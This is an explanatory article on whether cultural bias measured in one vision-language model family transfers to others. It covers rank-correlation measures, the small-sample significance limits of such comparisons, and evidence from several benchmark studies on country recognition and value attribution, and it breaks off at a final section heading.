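# Does cultural bias measured in one vision-language model family carry over to others?

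## What does it mean for two models to share a cultural bias?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as a large language model joined to a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers the language model can work with. Given a photograph of a market stall, such a model can name the fruit, guess the country or describe the seller. Its accuracy and its description of the seller can depend on the culture in the picture. Cultural bias is a systematic difference in a model's accuracy, attributions or judgements that depends on the culture shown or named.

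Researchers usually measure cultural bias on a small set of models tested together (a panel), and sometimes on just one, so their results may not hold for vision-language models in general. Howard and colleagues, who built their main analysis on six models, called their findings specific to those models but suggested that the patterns the models had in common are "more broadly informative". Whether they are depends on transfer, the extent to which a bias finding from one model predicts the finding in another. People use the word "transfer" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

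### Models and families

A model family is all the models one developer releases under one name, across sizes and versions. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen-VL, Google's Gemma and Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Some models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, while others are closed and available only through the developer's service. Current studies often mix the two. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which is about shopping choices and not culture, tested two small open-weight models, LFM2.5-VL and Qwen3.5, alongside the hosted Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash. Both groups include a Qwen model, so a comparison has to track family and access separately.

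Models within a family can also differ. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to name the country where a photograph was taken. The mix of countries they named varied widely even between Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-12B, two sizes of the same release. In Howard and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-3-12B answered questions about a depicted person's values, while the newer Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the time, leaving hardly any scores to compare. It is safer to say that two named models agree than that two families do, at least until someone has tested several members of each.

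### Three kinds of bias score

The most familiar score is an accuracy gap, where the model gets more answers right for some cultures than for others. Kadiyala and colleagues measured this with 100 images from each of 211 countries, taken from Country211, a collection of photographs with GPS coordinates. They tested models including the closed Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Gemma 3 and Aya Vision. When the models had to name the country without a list of options, average accuracy was 49% for South Asia, 44% for East Asia, 31% for Western Europe and 11% for Central America. Country is a rough proxy for culture here, since the collection includes landscapes and skies along with clothing, buildings and street signs. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) expresses the gap as a ratio, performance on Western examples divided by performance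 on East Asian ones. A ratio of 1 means no gap, and 2 means the model does twice as well on Western examples.

When a model attributes values to a person in a picture, there is no right answer to score it against. Howard and colleagues used pictures that place the same person in different religious, national or economic settings (a church or a mosque, say, or a poor home and a rich one) and asked each model what moral, ethical or political values the person holds. Another model then sorted the answers into the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a scheme from social psychology that includes Care, Loyalty and Authority. A setting's score for each category is the share of values sorted into it. Since the person stays the same, a difference between settings comes from the setting or from randomness in the model's answers. Some differences were large. For example, on a separate count of words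 that convey warmth, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.93 for the ethical values of people in a Christian church and 0.52 for people in a Hindu temple.

In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) showed models pairs of generated faces that differed along one adjustable feature, or slider, and asked which face better matched a quality such as "trustworthy" or "intelligent". The chosen face went into the next comparison, where another slider moved, and over 2,000 rounds the faces drifted towards the model's idea of the quality. All four models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL 235B) ended below 0.5, the value for no preference, on a slider automatically labelled "East Asian" for attractive, trustworthy, intelligent and hardworking. The study ranks features of images rather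 than cultures, so it is related evidence more than a direct example of shared cultural bias.

Image judgements are also easily swayed by details such as position, so two models can agree for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured whichever shelf was at the top of the picture, even when the picture was turned upside down. This is a good reason to randomise the order of each pair, as Cherep and colleagues did.

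Whatever kind of score it uses, such a study produces one number per culture for each model. Sorting those numbers gives the model's bias ordering, its ranking of cultures from most to least favoured. "Favoured" describes accuracy scores naturally, but it is only a convention for attributions, because ascribing more Authority values to someone does not clearly benefit them.

### What "the bias transfers" can mean

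Suppose one model is less accurate on photographs from Nigeria than on photographs from France. Saying that this bias transfers to another model could mean that the other model also treats cultures unequally in some way (existence), or that it also does worse on Nigeria than on France (direction). If the claim covers a longer list of cultures, it could mean that both models rank them in the same order (order), or that the accuracy gaps between cultures are the same size in both models (size). Each of these claims implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it.

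Two models can both be biased without sharing a bias. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the bias of three text-only models on survey personas from three countries and compared the scores with an analysis of variance. Some models were more biased than others overall (F = 56.5), and the pattern across countries also changed from model to model (an interaction between model and country, F = 26.4). All three models were therefore biased, but not in the same way. The interaction doesn't show whether the models ranked the countries differently, because it can also appear when two models rank them the same way but one has wider gaps between countries.

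Apparent cultural bias can also come from ordinary variation in a model's answers. Howard and colleagues compared how much a model's answers changed between settings with how much they changed when the setting stayed the same. For LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo-7B, variation within one setting accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity to culture.

The tables of Ananthram and colleagues clearly illustrate how the direction of a bias can carry over between models, although the models they tested (including BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and the first Qwen-VL) are now old. On multiple-choice questions in English about images from the two regions, all six models had a Western-to-East-Asian ratio above 1. The size of the bias varied, with ratios from 1.07 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 1.40 for mBLIP, so a team that tested only the LLaVA model would have reported a 7% advantage for Western images, while a team that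 tested only mBLIP would have reported 40%. The direction did not hold on every task. When the task was to match the emotion that viewers reported for a work of art, mBLIP's ratio was 0.96, a slight lean towards the Chinese-speaking annotators. The direction can also change within a single model. When Qwen-VL-7B named everyday objects from English- and Chinese-speaking countries, its ratio was 1.15 with English prompts and 0.95 with Chinese ones.

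Direction and order are the same thing when there are only two groups, but with three or more, models can all share a striking association even though their orderings agree rather loosely. The models that Cherep and colleagues tested all leaned the same way on the "East Asian" slider for four qualities. Yet across all the face sliders and qualities together, the rank correlation for the least similar pair of models was only 0.30.

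Models can also agree on which languages score highest and lowest without agreeing on the rest of the pattern. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) shows this in text-only models that grade answers in different languages, though it doesn't test images or compare cultures directly. Nearly every grader put Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic in the top quarter of scores, while Italian, French, Spanish and English clustered in the bottom quarter. But the Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to the distances between scores as well as their order, was weak between model families and near zero for some pairs. It reached 0.59 for two graders built on the same underlying model.

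### Which correlation?

Many correlations in this literature have no bearing on transfer. The one that matters here comes from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per culture. Correlating two models' rows across the columns shows whether they share a bias ordering.

Ranking models by how biased they are is a different exercise, because it reduces each model's row to a single number and doesn't rank cultures. Ranking the six models tested by Ananthram and colleagues by their regional ratio for naming objects, and again by their ratio for answering questions, gives two rankings that correlate at −0.31. The models that leaned furthest west on one task tended, if anything, to lean less far west on the other. This may matter to someone choosing a model.

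Howard and colleagues also measured the correlation between models and people. They ranked settings by how often a model attributes a value in each, ranked the corresponding groups of survey respondents by how strongly they endorse that value, and compared the two rankings. They used ranks because the model's shares and the survey's ratings have no common scale. For income and Authority, the correlation was negative in all six models, from −0.33 to −0.83. Lower-income respondents in the World Values Survey endorse Authority more, but the models attributed it more often to people pictured in richer homes.

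If six models err in the same direction, that is good evidence that they share a direction of bias, but weaker evidence than it seems that they rank groups in the same order. Suppose a survey ranks three income groups 1, 2, 3, one model ranks them 2, 3, 1, and another ranks them 3, 1, 2. Each model's ranking correlates with the survey's at −0.5, and the two models' rankings also correlate with each other at −0.5. Both models are equally far from the survey, yet they differ on most of the ordering. Similarly, two models can each match a survey moderately well and still have little in common.

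### Measuring agreement between two orderings

Three measures do most of the work. Write n for the number of cultures and d for the difference between the two ranks that a culture receives. If there are no ties, Spearman's ρ is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks. It runs from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The short formula is inaccurate when cultures tie. Giving tied cultures their average rank and computing the Pearson correlation directly fixes this.

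Kendall's τ works on pairs of cultures. Let C be the number of pairs that both models put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Pairwise agreement uses the same counts:

pairwise agreement = C / (n(n − 1)/2)

Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so chance agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 0. Howard and colleagues use pairwise agreement as their main measure when there are few settings, although they compare a model with a survey. Between two models, pairwise agreement is the probability that one model's ranking correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen cultures the other model favours. ρ has to be converted to give such a probability.

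Take six cultures. Model A ranks them 1 to 6, and model B ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5.

| Culture | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| U | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Six cultures make 15 pairs. The models disagree on three of them (P and Q, R and S, T and U) and agree on 12, which gives τ = 9/15 = 0.60 and a pairwise agreement of 12/15 = 0.80. Because all three values describe the same two lists, a reader who finds 0.83 in one paper and 0.60 in another should check which measure each paper used before comparing them.

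ρ and τ can also move apart. Suppose model B had kept most of the order and dropped only culture P from first place to fourth. Three pairs would still be in the wrong order, so τ and pairwise agreement would stay at 0.60 and 0.80. But ρ would fall to 0.66, because squaring makes one long move cost more than several short ones. If the worry is that a particular culture fares well in one model and badly in another, ρ is the more sensitive alarm.

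The ranking of regions by accuracy can change greatly with the question format. Kadiyala and colleagues give accuracy for sixteen world regions on the same photographs under three formats: naming the country freely, choosing from a list with random wrong answers, and choosing from a list whose wrong answers are mostly neighbouring countries. The regional rankings under free naming and random wrong answers correlate at ρ = 0.92, but those under free naming and neighbouring wrong answers correlate at only 0.26. Between the latter two formats, Southern Africa moves from twelfth place to first, and Central America from last to fifth. A list of neighbours measures how easily a model confuses a country with the ones around it. Since changing the question can reorder the regions this much, a low ρ between two models that faced different questions is no evidence that the models differ.

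### When there are only a few cultures

In the worked example, ρ is 0.83 and no culture moves by more than one place, but with only six cultures this agreement is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If model B's order were random, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely. Of these, 21 give a ρ of 0.83 or more and another 21 give −0.83 or less, so the exact two-sided p-value is 42/720, or about 0.06. The same test on τ gives a p-value of about 0.14.

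With only three cultures, no result can be statistically significant on its own. If there are no ties, there are six possible orders, and ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Perfect agreement comes up by chance one time in six, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/6, or 0.33. *The failure of the law of brevity in two New World primates* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández, 2012), a study of animal calls, gives the general rule that the smallest two-sided p for n items is 2/n!. At least five items are therefore needed for p to fall below 0.05.

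| Number of cultures | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided p | ρ needed for two-sided p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | out of reach |
| 4 | 24 | 0.08 | out of reach |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | below 0.001 | 0.65 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | below 0.001 | 0.45 |

The last column follows the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. With five cultures, only a perfect match between the rankings is significant. XYZ Homework's *Online Statistics Education* covers the next best case, where two neighbours are swapped, which gives ρ = 0.90 and a two-sided p of about 0.08. Published tables differ slightly. For twelve items, York lists 0.587 and a University of Washington table lists 0.591. Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation*,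 also noted inaccuracies in the tables of introductory textbooks. For small n, it is easier to have a computer count the possible rank orders.

A one-sided test makes significance easier to reach, and Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández recommend it for small sets when theory predicts the sign of the correlation. Transfer predicts a positive ρ, and a one-sided test on the worked example gives p = 0.03. Using this test is fair if the researchers chose it before they saw the data.

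Collecting more images per culture makes each score more precise, but it does not solve this problem, because the number of cultures stays the same. The animal studies show how a small sample can affect conclusions. The correlation between a call's frequency and its length was −0.36 (p = 0.4) among golden-backed uakaris, which have seven call types, and −0.43 (p = 0.01) among Formosan macaques, which have 35. The correlations are similar, but the uakaris looked like an exception to the law that more frequent calls are shorter, while the macaques looked like a confirmation. A study of five or six cultures that finds "no significant agreement" between two models may likewise have too few cultures to detect agreement.

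Many cultural studies are that small. Howard and colleagues had three income levels, five religions they could match to survey data, and five or six countries depending on the survey. Their −0.83 for income is an average over separate questions about moral, ethical and political values (−1, −1 and −0.5 would give it), since three settings can't produce that value in a single correlation. The income result is persuasive because it repeats across models. No single correlation over three income levels would have been enough. Comparing models with each other eases the limit slightly because it doesn't require survey data, so all eight countries in their image set can be used and the correlation threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.74.

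At the other end, with the 211 countries of Country211, a ρ of about 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level. Two models with a correlation that weak would agree on which of two countries ranks higher only slightly more than half the time. A significant ρ from a large set of cultures can therefore mean very little transfer, and a small set can give a non-significant ρ even when there is a lot of transfer.

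However many cultures are tested, ρ does not measure the size of a bias. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 81% on its best culture to 79% on its worst, and another's falls from 90% to 50% across the same cultures in the same order. Then ρ is exactly 1, although the gaps are 2 points and 40 points. The first model works about as well for people from the bottom-ranked culture as for anyone else, while the second fails them half the time. The first model's ordering may also be unstable. With 100 images per culture, chance typically shifts an accuracy near 80% by about 4 points, so a new set of images could reorder the whole list. An ordering's reliability is how well it reproduces on new items. Low reliability pulls ρ towards zero even between models with the same underlying bias, so careful comparisons correct for it and report a confidence interval for the result.

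## Do model families fail on the same cultures?

Models from different families score lowest on many of the same countries. It is harder to tell how well they agree on the other countries, because researchers usually average accuracy across models before ranking countries. If a country's mean accuracy is 30%, every model may have scored 30%, or half may have scored 60% and the rest zero.

The three broadest studies gave models different tasks. Kadiyala and colleagues asked models to name the country in a photograph. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) showed models a generated picture of something from everyday life, such as a dish or a sport, and asked which of four regions it belonged to. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues) asked for short answers about pictures of living heritage recorded by UNESCO, such as crafts, rituals and festivals.

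| Task | Places | Models | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country in a photograph | 211 countries | 6 (2 closed) | South Asia, 49% | Central America, 11% |
| Match a picture of everyday life to a region | 16 regions | 12 (1 closed) | China, 82% | Algeria, 53% |
| Answer a question about a heritage picture | 144 countries in six regions | 20 (5 closed) | Western Europe and North America, 24% | Sub-Saharan Africa, 9% |

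The heritage percentages are averages for the two largest open-weight models in GIMMICK, which tested 31 models in all, 11 of them text-only. In their main results, all three teams give averages or charts by region, and none correlates one model's ordering with another's. Kadiyala and colleagues ran a significance test on their six models, but it compares total accuracy, not the order of the countries.

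The best-known scores from BLEnD-Vis are 74.4% for the United States, 61.8% for Indonesia and 46.8% for North Korea, which came last. These scores combine three versions of each question, two of which have no image. On the image version alone, the United States comes third behind China and the United Kingdom, with all three within 1.4 points of each other. Indonesia scores 73% on this version, but West Java, an Indonesian province that the benchmark lists separately, scores only 59%, so a country's score can hide regional gaps as large as those between countries.

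### What an average can prove

When the average score across models is close to zero, every model must have scored low. Kadiyala and colleagues tested six models on 100 photographs per country, giving 600 answers for each country. When the models had to name the country without a list of options, they got 5 of the 600 right for the Central African Republic, 8 for Tonga and 3 for Eswatini. No single model can have recognised more than 8 of the 100 photographs from any of these countries, so all six failed on them.

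The same reasoning doesn't work at the top. Japan had the highest score, 487 correct answers out of 600, but one model could still have missed every photograph if the other five averaged 97%, though that is very unlikely. In the middle of the list, where most countries are, the averages are compatible with almost any amount of disagreement among the models.

GIMMICK comes a little closer to comparing models because it reports results by model size. On the heritage questions, every size group did best on three regions (Western Europe and North America, Eastern Europe, and Asia and the Pacific) and worst on sub-Saharan Africa. The Arab states and Latin America fell in between, in an order that depended on model size. The relative drop from Western Europe and North America to sub-Saharan Africa was 42% for closed models and 64% for open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. But each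 size group mixes several families, so the order of regions could still differ between families in the same group.

The task affected the ranking of regions more than model size did. When Schneider and colleagues asked models to choose the region a heritage item came from, the ranking was mostly inverted, with sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab states above the West. When they asked for the item's name, the regions differed little. The finding that models favour the West therefore holds only for some tasks, even when all the models tested show it.

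BLEnD-Vis charts accuracy by model and region. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a Chinese model, scored 95% on pictures from China and 67% on pictures from Algeria. Two American models, Molmo-7B-D and PaliGemma2-10B, scored 1.5 and 2.3 points higher on the United States than on China. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size, because BLEnD-Vis had only about 1,300 questions for the United States and 1,500 for China. These results are therefore weak evidence that the Chinese model favours China and the American models favour the United States.

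Changing the prompt or the picture can also show whether models fail on different cultures. Kadiyala and colleagues translated their multiple-choice prompts into Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, which changed average accuracy by less than two points. The few countries where accuracy did change were mostly ones where people speak the language of the prompt, and the change was not always in the expected direction. Portuguese prompts raised accuracy for Brazil but lowered it for Portugal. Rotating the photographs or removing their colour had larger effects, and the regions where accuracy fell most differed between models such as Aya Vision 32B and GPT-4o-mini, so two models that fail on the same cultures with clean photographs may fail on different ones with poor photographs.

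### A direct comparison, but of languages

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) measured agreement between models. It uses 953 pairs of images that differ in one edited detail, such as an elephant in place of a giraffe, and native speakers corrected the captions in 13 languages besides English. Models had to choose the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The images are the same in every language and mostly show North American scenes, so the study compares languages rather than cultures.

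Their agreement table is easy to misread as a set of correlations between language rankings. It actually contains Cohen's κ, which measures how often two models give the same answer to the same item, corrected for chance. If the models give the same answer on a share p of the items, and would do so on a share c by luck, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A κ of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Manea and colleagues calculated κ within each language and then averaged it over the 14 languages, so the average doesn't directly show which languages are hard for a model. But we can use their accuracy table to rank the languages for each model, and the last column below gives Spearman's ρ between those rankings.

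| Pair of models | κ, choosing a caption | κ, choosing an image | ρ between language rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 and Aya Vision | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Aya Vision | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL and Aya Vision | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
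| Gemma 3 and Jina VL | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Jina VL | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL and Jina VL | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Aya Vision and Jina VL | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Two models can often give the same answers but rank languages differently, or the reverse. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL give the same answers more often than almost any other pair, but their language rankings are the least alike of all ten pairs. Jina VL shows little agreement with any other model on which image to choose, yet its language ranking is fairly close to Qwen2.5-VL's.

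Part of the explanation is that accurate models agree whenever they are both right. If two models each get 90% of two-way choices right and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the items, for a κ of 0.64. A high κ between strong models is therefore weak evidence that they share a bias. Jina VL, by contrast, passed so few items that a few lucky answers could reorder its whole ranking. That ranking uses a strict score that requires every version of an item to be right, and the model passed only about 2 to 32 of the 953 items, depending on the language.

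The similarity between the models' rankings also depends a lot on Azerbaijani, the language in which all five did worst. Without it, the correlation between Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL falls from 0.44 to 0.30, and even 0.44 is below the roughly 0.54 needed for significance with 14 languages. English ranked first for Qwen3-VL and ninth for Gemma 3, although Gemma 3's scores for its top nine languages are so close that their order means little.

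Models can do worst in the same language without making the same mistakes. Manea and colleagues found that agreement on individual items was lowest in Azerbaijani, where the models did not agree with each other at all. A bias toward English captions also clearly did not transfer. When the right caption was in another language and the wrong one was in English, Gemma 3 had the strongest tendency to pick the English caption, while Qwen3-VL had almost none.

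### Shared wrong answers and unshared hard countries

Models' wrong answers can be more informative than their accuracy. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) asked models for the name and country of origin of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They added a flag or landmark from another country to the picture. They tested 14 model settings from five families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. All of these now have newer versions.

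Many wrong answers matched the planted flag or landmark. Among GPT-5's other mistakes, the most common answers were India (9.1%), China (6.7%) and Japan (3.0%). India and China were also among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model, so closed and open-weight families share these two common errors. Irawan and colleagues mapped the loss of accuracy by country only for GPT-5, so their study can't show whether the same countries are hard for all the models.

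Kadiyala and colleagues found something similar with different models and ordinary photographs. All six of their models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and the models often placed photographs from Africa and rural South America in India. India is on both lists, so the evidence that models use a country as a fallback is strongest for India.

A fallback answer also distorts the accuracy ranking. A model that defaults to "India" when uncertain will label many Indian photographs correctly without recognising anything in them. India had the second-highest accuracy in the study, at 78%, and some of that probably comes from guessing. If several families share the same fallback, the agreement at the top of their rankings will overstate how similar their cultural knowledge is.

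The clearest report of differences between model families is in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 5,095 multiple-choice questions about what people in a picture feel, believe or intend. The paper compares four open-weight models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-4 and InternVL-3.5-8B) by country. All four did well on Colombia and France, but their scores varied more on Norway, Nigeria, Bulgaria and Russia. Qwen2-VL got every question on Russia right, while InternVL scored roughly 70 to 75%. Qwen2.5-VL also dipped on Russia, so results differed even within the Qwen family.

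This is weak evidence of cultural disagreement. The comparison by country uses only 83 images from a collection that covers 30 countries, which is fewer than three per country if they are evenly spread. The images may not matter much either, since Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.2% on this part of the benchmark with them and 94.0% without them. Al Nazi and colleagues suspect that recent models often choose the most positive-sounding answer. A gap between two models on "Russia" may therefore come from the wording of a few dozen questions.

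### Hard cultures or hard pictures?

If the photographs from one country are harder than the rest, every model will do worse there. The models' orderings will then agree even if none of them is biased. Roughly speaking, a model's accuracy on a culture is a sum of five parts:

accuracy = the model's general ability + the ease of that culture's items + bias common to all models + bias specific to this model + chance

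A high ρ between models can come from shared bias, from how easy the items are, or from both. Adding more models doesn't help separate the two causes, because each is the same for every model on the panel.

Suppose 60 of 100 photographs from France contain a readable sign, but only 20 of 100 from Chad do. Suppose also that a model recognises 80% of photographs with signs and 20% of those without, whichever country they come from. It will score 56% on France and 32% on Chad. Every model that can read signs will show a similar gap, even though the country itself doesn't affect its accuracy. The gap disappears if we compare only the photographs with signs. Kadiyala and colleagues sorted their photographs into nine categories, including text, buildings and vegetation, so their data would allow this kind of comparison. They also acknowledge that some photographs would be difficult even for a local.

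Errors in labels or scoring can have the same effect. In the free-answer version of their test, Namibia scored exactly zero with all six models. When given a list of options, the same models got 83 to 85% of the Namibian photographs right. The test matched answers to standard country codes, and Namibia's two-letter code is NA, which common data software reads as a missing value. A bug of this kind is a more plausible explanation than none of the six models knowing of Namibia. Svalbard also scored zero, but the cause may be different, since a model that answers "Norway" is arguably right.

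The Central African Republic looks more like a real failure. When the models chose from the right country and four random ones, they got 50% of its photographs right, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the photographs contain useful clues. But the models got 92% right for Japan in the same format, and the photographs may still account for much of that difference.

Tan and colleagues' results help to rule out bad pictures as the main reason some regions are harder in BLEnD-Vis. An image generator that draws Algerian life badly would hurt every model tested on Algeria. Reviewers rejected 5.4% of a sample of 500 images, but the sample had only about 31 images per region, so the overall rate is weak evidence about any one region. Better evidence comes from the questions that named the dish or sport in words and had no image. On these, the average ranking of the 16 regions was nearly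 the same as with images (ρ = 0.94), so whatever makes Algeria and North Korea hard is mostly present without the pictures. Those regions may still be harder because the facts chosen for them are more obscure.

In GIMMICK, telling a model which country a picture came from raised its accuracy by around half in most regions, and nearly doubled it for sub-Saharan Africa in two large InternVL models. Many of the African questions were therefore answerable, and the models had failed partly because they didn't recognise the place. The hint doesn't necessarily remove the regional gap, because doubling a score of 9% adds 9 points, while raising 24% by half adds 12.

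The best control is to keep the picture the same and change only the culture or language. MultiInpaintCOCO does this for languages, so hard images can't explain why models do worse in Azerbaijani. Bad translations are an unlikely explanation too, because MEXMA-SigLIP2, which matches images to captions and doesn't write answers, scored 66% in Azerbaijani and 68% in English. If the Azerbaijani captions were badly wrong, it should have done badly too. The other models' low Azerbaijani scores are therefore mostly due to the models themselves. Howard and colleagues apply a similar idea to culture by showing models the same person in different settings, although they measure the values models attribute to the person, not accuracy.

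With ordinary photographs, where this isn't possible, researchers can compare models with people. Several people from each country would try to pick out photographs of their own country from a mixed set. If locals recognise 90% of the photographs from both Japan and Tonga, while models recognise 81% of the Japanese ones and 1% of the Tongan ones, the difference comes from the models. If locals recognise only 10% of the Tongan photographs, most of the gap comes from the choice of photographs. Al Nazi and colleagues measured human accuracy at 98% overall, but not by country.

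A second set of photographs from the same countries would catch problems specific to the first. Kadiyala and colleagues ran their experiments three times, and no country's accuracy moved by more than about 1.5 points. But they used the same photographs each time, so an unrepresentative set would have skewed the results in the same way on every run.

A difficult photograph can explain why a model is wrong, but not why models from five families so often answer India or China. The models may be making a reasonable guess, since these are the two most populous countries, but this is a poor strategy on a test with equal numbers of photographs from every country. These errors also matter outside the test, because people from less famous places see their food and clothes credited to the same few countries, whichever model they use.

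## Do model families attribute the same values to people in the same cultural settings?

Model families agree fairly well on how a person's values vary with income, but much less on how they vary with religion or nationality. The main evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, who kept the person in the picture the same and changed only the setting.

### How the study works

For Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals*, researchers generated 7,200 pictures of people who varied in race, age and gender, then used an image editor to place these people in real photographs. Each counterfactual set shows one person in every setting of one type, such as the same young man in a church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Hindu temple, a Buddhist temple and a Shinto shrine.

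| Type of setting | Settings | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |
| Total | 17 | 10,331 | 59,827 |

To make sure the settings were still recognisable after editing, the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-32B identify each background, and they replaced the pictures it got wrong. This may favour Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model from the same family, which recognised 86% of the religious settings and 84% of the countries, more than any other model tested. LLaVA-v1.6 recognised 58% and 23%.

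Howard and colleagues showed the pictures to six open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Molmo-7B. They sampled three answers to each question about the person's moral, ethical or political values. With three more sizes of InternVL3, this came to 4.8 million answers. GPT-5.4 then sorted the values into six moral foundations.

These labels are usable but not precise. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three other models on 76% of a large sample of values. The other models confirmed only about two thirds of its Authority labels, making Authority one of the two weakest categories.

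To compare the models with people, Howard and colleagues used the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), with 5,312 respondents in 22 countries, and the World Values Survey (WVS), with 97,220 respondents in 66. The WVS doesn't measure moral foundations directly, so three models selected the questions that fit each foundation. Across the 15 countries in both surveys, the two sets of results ranked countries similarly on Authority, Loyalty and Sanctity (ρ of 0.84 to 0.90) but not on the other foundations, so every comparison with a survey uses only these three foundations.

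### Matching a survey and matching each other

The study's main results are average correlations between a model and a survey. None of them compares one model with another.

| Model | Nationality, MFQ-2 | Nationality, WVS | Religion, WVS | Income, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.43 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
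| InternVL3-8B | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

No model leads on more than one type of setting. Even for nationality, the best-matching model depends on the survey. Qwen3.6 falls from 0.73 on one survey to 0.18 on the other, while LLaVA rises from 0.09 to 0.50. The six models' rankings on the two surveys correlate at only −0.09. Part of this difference may come from the choice of countries, because the two comparisons share only India, Morocco and the United States.

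Two models with identical orderings would get identical scores, so the spread in each column shows that the orderings differ, but not by how much. To measure the difference, we can use the study's appendix, which lists the average share of each foundation in each setting for every model except Qwen3.6. The table below correlates these shares across the six religious settings for three of the models. It leaves out Molmo and LLaVA, whose shares often vary so little that rounding to two decimals hides their order.

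| Pair of models | Sanctity | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 and InternVL3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

Qwen2.5-VL's and Gemma 3's rankings of the religious settings are almost unrelated. For example, Gemma 3 attributes more Authority values to people in a church than in any other setting except a Shinto shrine, while Qwen2.5-VL attributes the fewest to people in a church. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 are the most similar pair on all three foundations, but they aren't fully separate families, because InternVL3 contains a Qwen2.5 language model. With only six settings, a correlation between two models' rankings has to reach 0.89 to be significant, and none of them does.

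Across the eight countries, the closest pair of models is Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 for the moral foundation of Loyalty (0.79), but Gemma 3 and InternVL3 for Authority (0.85). Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 are again unrelated on Authority (0.03).

The models agree much more about income. All five models with published shares attributed Sanctity most often to people in low-income homes and Loyalty least often to people in high-income homes (for LLaVA, high and middle income tie on Loyalty after rounding). The survey respondents' reports about themselves show the same two tendencies.

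### Authority and income: does "six of six" hold up?

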